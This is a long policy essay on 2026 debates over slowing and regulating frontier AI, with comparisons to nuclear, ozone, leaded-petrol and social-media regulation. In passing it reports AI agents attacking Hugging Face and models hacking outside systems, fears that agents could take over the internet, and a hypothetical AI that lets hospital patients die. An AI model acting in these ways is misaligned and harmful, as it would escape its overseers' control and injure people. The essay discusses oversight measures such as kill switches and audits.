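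He also explained that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, because he saw no other way to remain at the frontier. Yet he did not think greatly accelerating this research was right for the field as a whole. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down but still expect to lose by slowing down alone. The Rundown AI pointed out that his essay did not settle which labs would take part, what would make them slow down or who would check that they did.

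Two days later Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him publicly. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

Anthropic's chief executive joined in on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents could do far more damage than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed that the industry should slow down (AFP, *Anthropic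 Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree*, 2026).

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains Amodei's plan:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its training and safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles, which presumably include competition law.
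3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Amodei did not want training to stop. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve safety.

These calls asked for restrictions on the companies' own work, unlike the one-sentence statement that Altman and Amodei signed in 2023. Amodei's evaluators would also help verify a slowdown, a problem that the pause letter left open. However, they would be most useful inside companies that cooperate, and the plan's third step depends on governments that may refuse to take part.

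### OpenAI's case for a closing window

Three days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had argued for urgent legislation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane thought policymakers had limited time to establish safeguards before AI's capabilities outpaced the institutions responsible for governing it. He compared this to a "defenders window", the limited time in which defenders can use the best AI to repair important systems before attackers everywhere have similar tools.

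Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, thought the window was closing mainly for technical reasons. In his view, AI was already speeding up the research that produces the next models, and other developers' models, including open ones anyone can download, would increasingly approach the abilities of today's best systems. If he is right, the chance to legislate could disappear even if voters stay worried.

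He concluded that Congress should pass mandatory national requirements before it adjourned, even if they were imperfect. The rules would cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports, and would apply only to the few companies with the most capable models. Until Congress acted, OpenAI would keep supporting state laws. It endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature, including one to designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks and one to set standards for AI auditors.

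Lehane's argument is a good reason to legislate soon but little help in choosing which bill to pass. A modest law that created a well-staffed office might be worth passing quickly, because agencies tend to outlast the concern that led to them. But if the law also overrode stronger state rules, it could leave the public worse protected, and Congress might not return to the subject for years.

OpenAI also has some control over how fast the window closes. Lehane wrote that the company would slow or stop work when the risk was unacceptable, but it was building automated AI researchers at the time. He was also reluctant to restrict open models, although their progress was one of his reasons for urgency. These points suggest that OpenAI could have given Congress a little more time, though they do not refute him, since a single company cannot hold back the whole field.

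### Suspicion of the companies' motives

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, thought the industry's lobbying contradicted its warnings. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Lehane, however, listed independent audits in Massachusetts among the measures OpenAI had supported. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI had opposed an earlier version of the Massachusetts measure or changed its position. Lehane acknowledged that the company had reconsidered some bills it had previously declined to endorse.

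In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he doubted that the industry should regulate itself. An agreed slowdown could help a leading company keep its lead. Vice President JD Vance was suspicious for a similar reason. He told reporters it felt odd that so many AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and compared their requests to a Trojan horse (AP, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’*, 2026).

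Self-interest does not fully explain the warnings. Coxon gave up a job at one of the companies, and a slower pace would also cost their suppliers money. Stocks slipped on the first trading day after Amodei's essay because investors expected lower demand for chips and data centres. A company can have a commercial motive and still be right about the danger.

A more useful test is what the companies do when acting on a warning would go against their interests. OpenAI's record on this test is mixed. It paused training, but the New York Times reported in late September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the report came out during a keynote where Altman was presenting new products, many designed to make AI more independent.

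### "The Chinese won't pause"

The Trump administration thought slowing down was itself dangerous. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Trump wrote on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China.

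Bessent's argument is strongest against a long American halt that China doesn't match. It is much weaker against audits or incident reports, which would take up only a small part of a frontier developer's budget. If the United States really was at least a year ahead, as Trump claimed, it could accept some delay and stay ahead, although a government that values its lead may not want to give up any of it.

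The companies had partly anticipated the objection. Altman wrote that competition did not justify recklessness and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Amodei wanted to combine a slowdown with tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and stronger protection against the theft of American models. This might preserve the American lead, but it could also make China less willing to cooperate on the third step of his plan.

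Trump also had an economic motive. In another post that day he wrote, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" AP reports that building AI infrastructure had accounted for a large share of economic growth in his second term. This is some evidence that entrenchment was already affecting policy. Trump was defending the investment boom, and an economy can come to depend on building AI before most businesses depend on using it.

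### What Congress tried to pass

The warnings came less than two months before the midterm elections, a bad time for legislation. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the midterms was essentially gone. Republican senator John Kennedy told them that an AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably also in the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

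Kennedy tried anyway with a short bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would have required anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a "kill switch" controlled by the company. He asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, another Republican, objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the subject. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay. Schumer's forums in 2023 had also caused delay.

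Paul argued that AI would be everywhere in the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A tighter definition of "advanced" might have resolved his objection. Still, the objection shows how wide use of AI can hinder a rule aimed at a few developers, because legislators may worry about every product that depends on those developers' models.

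Senators were negotiating a more ambitious bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Negotiators also considered preempting state laws and adding a power to block models. The duty of care resembles the legal safety standard in California's vetoed SB 1047 more than the frameworks that developers write themselves under SB 53. Such a duty can keep up with the technology because the steps considered reasonable change over time, but companies may not know whether they have complied until the government challenges them.

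Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat working with him, ruled out committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated that they did not yet have bipartisan agreement.

Other senators had their own bills. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on theirs. In his letter to Altman, Blumenthal argues for mandatory independent audits, which his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require. Cruz blocked a bill by the Democrat Mark Warner to create an AI Safety Board. According to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI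 safety bill after Republican objection*, the Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, so lack of time alone did not prevent legislation.

The House already had a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Covering internal use is important because OpenAI never intended to release one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. However, officials might struggle to show that a disaster was imminent before it had begun. The July attack, for example, gave no public warning.

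Congress was better prepared than in 2023 because Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft law in June, a month before the attack. This time the advocates lacked a willing president, enough time before the election and a text that both parties accepted.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei responded to Trump's executive order by proposing mandatory third-party testing. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

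Under Anthropic's bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the commerce secretary act on his or her own finding. A court hearing would make it harder for a president to punish a company he disliked, a realistic concern for Anthropic after its treatment in June. But the hearing would also take time, and a judge might have to decide a technical question within hours.

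The bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The episode gives some support to Bores's suspicion, since the company calling most prominently for a slowdown had privately drafted a milder law than the one on offer. But even the leaked version would have given the government a power that no American law on frontier AI had granted.

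In November, Amodei (2026) set out public principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and argued that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices and on whether anyone requires them to hold back a dangerous model.

### The White House accord

On September 29, the day Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks had stalled, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

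1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

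The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. The accord's text says laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Basu reports that Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

It resembles the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained in July 2023, but it also calls for an outside auditor and a board committee, which makes it harder for managers to ignore bad news. The internal controls also apply during training, because the Hugging Face attack showed that models can already do harm at that stage. Like Biden's list, though, it does not specify any result that would stop a release, and no official can enforce it.

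On December 3, the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors could therefore start work before they know what standards to apply. The companies should still have auditors a year before Illinois begins to require them, but because these measures are voluntary, a company can abandon them quickly.

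| Measure | What it asks of developers | Can the government stop a model? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Proof of reasonable precautions | Yes, in the version under discussion | Talks stalled in September |
| AI Emergency Button Act | A kill switch | No, the company controls the switch | Paul blocked it |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety assessments, audits and incident reports | Yes, by emergency order | Trahan is rewriting it |
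| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluation by outsiders who need no licence | Yes, if a court accepts that catastrophe is imminent | Anthropic promised changes |
| White House accord | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | No | In effect, with the first deadline on December 31 |

### The midterms and the next Congress

On November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues give the seat counts as at least 259 to 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AI seems to have mattered more to voters than it had in the spring, since over half told an exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But those answers could reflect concern about electricity bills and local construction as well as catastrophe, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. The election therefore gave Democrats a reason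 to act on AI, but not necessarily on loss of control.

The new Congress, the 120th, will have several AI bills to consider. A proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill prohibiting models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown, but only after a system has caused certain catastrophic incidents. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards with independent verification.

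Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement and would override only state laws that are less strict. This may please safety advocates and the states. But the bill will need Republican votes, and if Obernolte withdraws, it will lose a Republican sponsor who has worked on the subject.

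Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because they would lose jurisdiction. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that legislators have not agreed on a new Senate committee or on preemption. If these disputes last into the summer, the period of greatest attention could pass before they are settled.

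There are some signs of cooperation. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. Cruz, who will lose his chairmanship in January, has said he hopes for agreement on catastrophic risk. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for mandatory audits, told AP she was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier, because the public was more engaged and states had begun passing laws.

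The larger obstacle is Trump, who remains president until January 2029 and can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill, this would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill would normally need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster before it even reached him. Four seems achievable, since Kennedy and Hawley have put forward AI bills, but an override would require eleven to openly defy the president on a subject he treats as part of his legacy.

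Democrats could look for a bill Trump would sign. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that they align their proposals with the White House's framework from March, which covers child protection and electricity prices, among other subjects. That might produce a law, but it could easily omit catastrophic risk. They could also try to make the accord's outside audits compulsory. Trump has already endorsed the audits and signed a text that allows for future laws, so he would find this harder to denounce than a licensing system. But a law limited to audits would not let officials stop a model that failed one.

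## Nuclear power, CFCs and leaded petrol

It is too early to know what laws, if any, the alarm of 2026 will lead to, but the histories of some older technologies are more complete. Nuclear power had three famous accidents, each followed by calls for stricter international rules, with very different results. CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and lead in petrol were both in mass use when governments phased them out, so they help test the idea that entrenched technologies escape strong rules.

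### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. Because instruments wrongly showed that the valve had closed, the staff did not realise the reactor was losing water. They cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the 2 million people nearby received an average radiation dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray. Investigators found no detectable effects on anyone's health.

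People were still frightened. About 140,000 left the area, and public support for building more nuclear plants fell from about 60 percent to 45 percent. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to cover it up, had come out twelve days earlier, and journalists often compared the accident to the film. The plant's spokesmen added to the distrust by making reassuring statements they later had to take back.

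The accident led to many reforms in the United States. The NRC lists better operator training, a duty to report significant events immediately, and at least two resident inspectors at every plant. The industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. Companies had good reason to police one another, since an accident at any plant would have hurt them all.

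These reforms are compatible with Birkland's view that the accident changed policy less than the Exxon Valdez oil spill did. Most of them did not need a new law, because the NRC already licensed every reactor and could tighten its own requirements. The agency is also not a neutral judge of its own improvement, and internal reports from the following years described missed inspections and a lack of technical knowledge. The accident was not the main reason American companies stopped ordering reactors. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) points out that safety rules were already getting stricter and companies had cancelled many planned plants before the accident.

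Abroad, the accident led only to advisory guidelines. Governments discussed a binding agreement on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another afterwards, but they expected the negotiations to take a long time, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued the guidelines first, in 1984 and 1985. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) describes the guidelines as a possible basis for a later treaty, and they did later serve as that basis.

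### Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned, spreading radioactive material across Europe. About 30 people died within three months. The World Health Organization estimates that radiation from the accident will cause about 9,000 cancer deaths, although other experts dispute the figure. More than 300,000 people eventually had to leave their homes. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later.

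Governments adopted two conventions on September 26, five months after the explosion. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other commits countries to cooperate in providing help. The first took effect a month later and the second in February 1987. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, the notification treaty now has 136 parties. The negotiators needed only four months, partly because they could start from the guidelines that followed Three Mile Island.

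This is very fast for a treaty, but neither convention required anyone to run a safer reactor, a more difficult argument that negotiators had put off. Governments did not adopt a Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, and it took effect in 1996, ten years after the accident. It set out general principles and relied on countries to review one another's reports, with no sanctions for poor performance. New rules on compensation took even longer, in a convention that governments adopted in 1997 and that came into force in 2015.

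Alarm therefore led governments to accept undemanding duties quickly and demanding ones slowly or in a weak form. Notifying neighbouring countries of an accident causes a government some embarrassment, whereas rebuilding its reactors could cost billions. The closest AI equivalent of the 1986 conventions is the planned incident channel between the United States and China. A joint limit on AI development would be much closer to the safety convention.

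Some countries went further at home. Italy closed all its nuclear plants after a referendum, and the Soviet Union slowed the construction of new ones. Across Europe, how strongly people reacted had little to do with how much fallout their country received. Whether campaigners had political allies seems to have mattered more, at least for policy. Nuclear power was about as popular in West Germany as in France, but West German campaigners had the new Green Party on their side, while French campaigners had no comparable ally and failed to stop new plants.

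### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. About 160,000 people fled. Models suggest that the radiation will cause around 130 cancer deaths, too few to detect in health statistics. The accident has the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents, the same as Chernobyl.

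The IAEA (2011) reported to its members that September that its head, Yukiya Amano, had proposed reviewing the safety of one nuclear plant in ten, chosen at random. Governments greatly weakened the idea before adopting it. In an early draft of the agency's action plan, countries would "commit to periodically invite" reviews. The later text only "strongly encouraged" them to host reviews voluntarily, according to Ahram Online's *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened*. Diplomats said the United States, India, Pakistan and China were among the countries stressing the role of national regulators, while France wanted stricter international action.

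The IAEA's board approved the plan on September 13, 2011, and Germany immediately criticised it as vague and voluntary, according to DW's *'Too weak'* (2011). The plan covered twelve areas, from emergency preparedness to research, but created no binding duties.

Switzerland then tried to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require plants to have back-up systems for containing radioactive material after an accident. In February 2015, 77 countries adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes Hans Wanner, Switzerland's top nuclear safety official, who thought the resistance was mainly political but said many countries also feared "massive additional costs" from upgrading old plants. More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old. This is fairly direct evidence that entrenchment can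 weaken an international rule. A similar requirement for future reactors only would have threatened far fewer owners.

National governments were stricter than the treaty. Japan shut down all its reactors, though it later restarted some, and Germany decided to close all of its. Both countries relied heavily on nuclear power at the time, but they could maintain their electricity supply by burning more coal and gas, although this was expensive and polluting.

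### Five conditions for an international agreement

AI governance researchers have used these accidents and other crises to propose five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a warning shot. An institution with technical expertise must already exist and be able to bring governments together. The cause of the event must be clear. The harm must cross borders, so that several countries have a reason to prevent a repeat. The important governments must want broadly the same thing, and someone must have a solution ready.

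| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes, after initial Soviet secrecy | Yes |
| Cross-border harm | No | Yes, across much of Europe | Very little |
| Political alignment | Weak | Strong, with both superpowers in favour | Weak, with the US and Russia against binding rules |
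| Available solution | Partly, for American plants but not as a treaty | Yes, in the IAEA's guidelines | Yes, but an expensive one |
| International result | Advisory guidelines | Two conventions within five months | A voluntary plan and a non-binding declaration |

The IAEA existed at the time of all three accidents, and nobody could seriously doubt which plant was responsible. These two conditions may be necessary, but they cannot explain why the results differed. Cross-border harm and political alignment were both present only after Chernobyl. Three cases are too few to show which of these mattered more, and the cross-border harm probably helped cause the political alignment.

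Political alignment is also the hardest condition to check in advance. If the main evidence that governments were aligned is that they signed a treaty, alignment cannot explain why they signed it. Loose definitions of a policy window have the same problem. For Chernobyl there is some independent evidence of alignment, since the American and Soviet leaders, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, both called for international action on nuclear safety.

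The list also leaves out the cost of the solution, which probably mattered at least as much as any of its five items. The amendment that governments rejected in 2015 would have cost far more than the 1986 conventions.

COVID-19 suggests that cross-border harm alone does not ensure a quick or enforceable agreement. The pandemic hurt every country, and the World Health Organization already existed, but its members still took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They adopted it in May 2025 without the United States, and nobody has direct power to enforce it. Governments also argued about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory, an obstacle that the Chernobyl negotiators did not face.

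Several of the conditions are weak or missing for AI. No international body has the IAEA's combination of expertise and authority, although Norway and Finland have proposed exploring one. The cause of an AI incident may be visible only in a company's private records. Harm could easily cross borders, since AI agents can reach computers anywhere, but the United States and China do not yet agree on binding limits.

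### CFCs and the ozone layer

A technology can attract regulation without an accident. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam because the gases are stable and do not burn. Their stability also lets them drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone.

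The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. This was relatively easy because manufacturers already had other propellants. The chemical industry argued that the theory of ozone depletion was unproven and delayed broad limits on CFCs in refrigeration and other uses for about a decade. Growth in those uses largely offset the fall in spray-can use. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research into substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked less likely.

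In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. The discovery could have influenced the Montreal Protocol of 1987 but not the Vienna Convention, which governments had adopted in March 1985, although AI Impacts lists both treaties as results of it. The convention was a framework that required no cuts, but it gave the UN Environment Programme a negotiating process before public concern rose.

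The Montreal Protocol originally required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments then strengthened it several times. Rich countries ended almost all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and governments later added a fund to help poorer members pay for the change. Every UN member has ratified it, and the world has phased out about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

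DuPont supported international limits on CFCs from 1986 and could expect to do well in a market for newer, more expensive chemicals. The usual explanation, that it stopped opposing the rules because it had developed profitable alternatives, is only partly right, since it could not yet supply most of them. The company thought substitutes would take about five years, provided that regulation created a market for them. The prospect of substitutes made the Montreal Protocol possible, and companies finished developing them because of the treaty.

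The protocol also weakens the claim that clear attribution has to come before regulation. When governments signed it in September 1987, scientists were still flying the aircraft missions that gave the strongest evidence linking the ozone hole to CFCs. Negotiators could act on incomplete evidence because they started with moderate cuts and scheduled regular scientific reviews, after which they could tighten the rules. This is close to the corrigible decision-making that Collingridge recommended.

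Reagan's administration generally opposed regulation but pushed for a strong ozone treaty. His secretary of state, George Shultz, found the scientific evidence convincing. An administration's general philosophy is therefore an imperfect guide to how it will respond to a particular danger. This is relevant to Trump's remaining two years in office.

The delay caused harm that later action could not undo. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and scientists do not expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 condition until around 2066. Until then, people receive more ultraviolet radiation. AI Impacts cites a UN estimate that a 10 percent loss of ozone would cause an additional 300,000 cases of the less dangerous skin cancers and 4,500 of melanoma.

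### Leaded petrol

Lead in petrol took much longer to remove, even though the danger was easier to understand. In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and public health experts warned against adding it to petrol in 1922, a few months before the first petrol station sold the fuel.

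In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the lead additive used in petrol at a refinery in New Jersey. They had suffered hallucinations and violent fits, and newspapers covered the deaths widely. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. The Surgeon General, the chief federal public health official, called a conference for May 1925, and the manufacturer, Ethyl Corporation, suspended sales.

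Conditions in this policy window strongly favoured regulation, because the event was sudden, the cause was clear, and drivers had managed without leaded petrol two years earlier. But the Surgeon General's committee concluded in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban, as long as companies took precautions. Sales resumed, and by the mid-1930s about 90 percent of American petrol contained lead. The committee had studied the effects for only a few months, so it asked for further research, but the government did not fund it. Industry funded most of the work on the subject for the next four decades, and the industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, argued that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted the fuel.

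The deaths also drew attention to the wrong danger. They showed that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill factory workers, and better factories reduced that risk. Critics such as the physician Alice Hamilton were at least as worried that small amounts of lead from exhaust would build up in streets and in people's bodies, a harm that no sudden event ever demonstrated.

Ethanol also prevents engine knocking and was a partial substitute for tetraethyl lead from the start, but General Motors could control only tetraethyl lead with a patent. A substitute is therefore of limited use if dominant companies prefer the original product.

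A different environmental problem finally changed the industry's position. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in exhaust pollution, and carmakers met the new standards by fitting catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so General Motors, which had helped to introduce leaded petrol, had a commercial reason to want it gone. From 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required large petrol stations to stock unleaded fuel.

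The EPA also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in ordinary petrol for health reasons. Ethyl Corporation sued, but in 1976 a federal appeals court let the agency act on a significant risk without proving that lead in petrol had already harmed people. A regulator trying to prevent an AI catastrophe would need a similar power.

During the phase-out, new cars ran on unleaded petrol, while owners of old cars could keep buying leaded petrol for years. As the old cars wore out, fewer people had a reason to object. The EPA cut the permitted lead content by about 90 percent in the mid-1980s, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from January 1, 1996. Algeria, the last country where drivers could buy it, stopped sales in July 2021.

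| | CFCs | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent early warning | 1974 | 1922 |
| First lasting national restrictions | 1978 | 1970s |
| End of general use or production in the US | 1996 | 1996 |
| Main phase-out complete worldwide | 2010 | 2021 |
| Years from warning to phase-out in the US | 22 | 74 |
| Years from warning to phase-out worldwide | 36 | 99 |

The delay in phasing out leaded petrol did great harm to public health. Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to it had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a combined 824 million points, or between two and three points each on average. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending the fuel's use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

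CFCs and leaded petrol are strong evidence against the claim that mass use makes a technology impossible to restrict. But people kept their refrigerators and cars. Regulators phased out one ingredient, companies replaced it, and most consumers hardly noticed. In both cases a large company eventually gained from the change. These are also the best-known successes, so they probably make such phase-outs look more common than they are.

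Entrenchment still delayed change, because it gave the industries decades of revenue and influence to use in resisting it. A society can survive that kind of delay when the harm builds up gradually, though the harm can be terrible. AI may also lack an equivalent of unleaded petrol, a safer version that does the same job for most users.

### Social media

American politicians mention social media more often than any other example when they explain why they should not wait to regulate AI. Facebook launched in 2004, and the platforms grew under Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Concern rose repeatedly, including in 2018, when the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and in 2021, when the former employee Frances Haugen released Facebook's internal research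 on harm to teenagers.

Congress held many hearings but passed little. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect children, but that Congress ended without a House vote on the bill. A lack of attention does not explain this outcome, because the bill had near-unanimous support in the Senate and senators had seen parents of dead children at the hearings.

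Several differences from leaded petrol help explain the result. Researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers and which features are responsible. The US constitution protects speech, so courts have blocked some state laws. Social media also has no simple substitute. A rival network is of little use to someone whose friends are all on the old one, and the features that critics dislike, such as endless personalised feeds, are a large part of what the companies sell to advertisers.

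Yet other governments have passed stronger rules than the United States. The EU adopted binding duties for large platforms in 2022, backed by fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Australia went further and barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms from December 2025, when most Australian teenagers already used them. The ban is difficult to enforce because teenagers can lie about their age, but it is a strong measure, adopted very late. So entrenchment alone cannot explain why the American rules are weak. Entrenchment seems to matter more where the harm is disputed and opponents have several stages at which they can block a bill.

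### The dispute over AI warning shots

Many people who worry about AI hope that a limited disaster will lead to new AI law, as Chernobyl led to new nuclear law. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make a careful version of this argument in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the think tank Chatham House. They think binding international rules are nearly impossible now because the United States and China put national advantage first, but that a crisis could change this by making inaction too harmful and temporarily weakening the people who normally block agreements.

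Besides Chernobyl, they discuss the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to much stricter international standards for banks. All the major economies were in trouble at once, officials understood how the trouble had spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. An AI crisis might have none of these features. For example, it could badly damage one country and give its rival an advantage, and the rival would then have less reason to cooperate.

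Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties in advance, give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and build the technical means to shut models down, because they do not expect a crisis to produce good rules by itself. The Chernobyl conventions support this advice, since the earlier guidelines saved a lot of time. Fukushima suggests that preparation is not always enough, because powerful governments refused to pay for the result even though the institution, the treaty and a specific amendment were all in place.

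Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks many advocates expect warning shots to spare them the work of persuasion. She thinks an event only works as a warning if people already have a picture of the world in which it means something. They must quickly recognise it as a sign of danger, and it must point to an obvious next step.

Elmore illustrates this with a hypothetical AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and decides to let several thousand patients die. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty software update. Lawyers offer whatever explanation suits their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have formed an opinion or lost interest, and some do not believe the findings. She concludes that campaigners should do the same patient work whether or not they expect a disaster.

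Three Mile Island partly supports her. *The China Syndrome* had already given the public a story that the accident fitted, and that probably mattered more than the tiny dose of radiation. But such preparation does not have to be accurate to alarm people. In a New York Times poll, 36 percent of respondents thought the accident could produce a mushroom cloud, which is physically impossible in such a reactor. People who misunderstand a technology this badly are less likely to demand the right rules for it.

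Some readers agreed with Elmore about persuasion but replied that expecting a window should still change what advocates do. Advocates might keep finished proposals in reserve, build relationships with officials before asking for anything, and avoid claims that would damage the credibility they will need when the window opens. This seems right, and it also follows from Kingdon's model.

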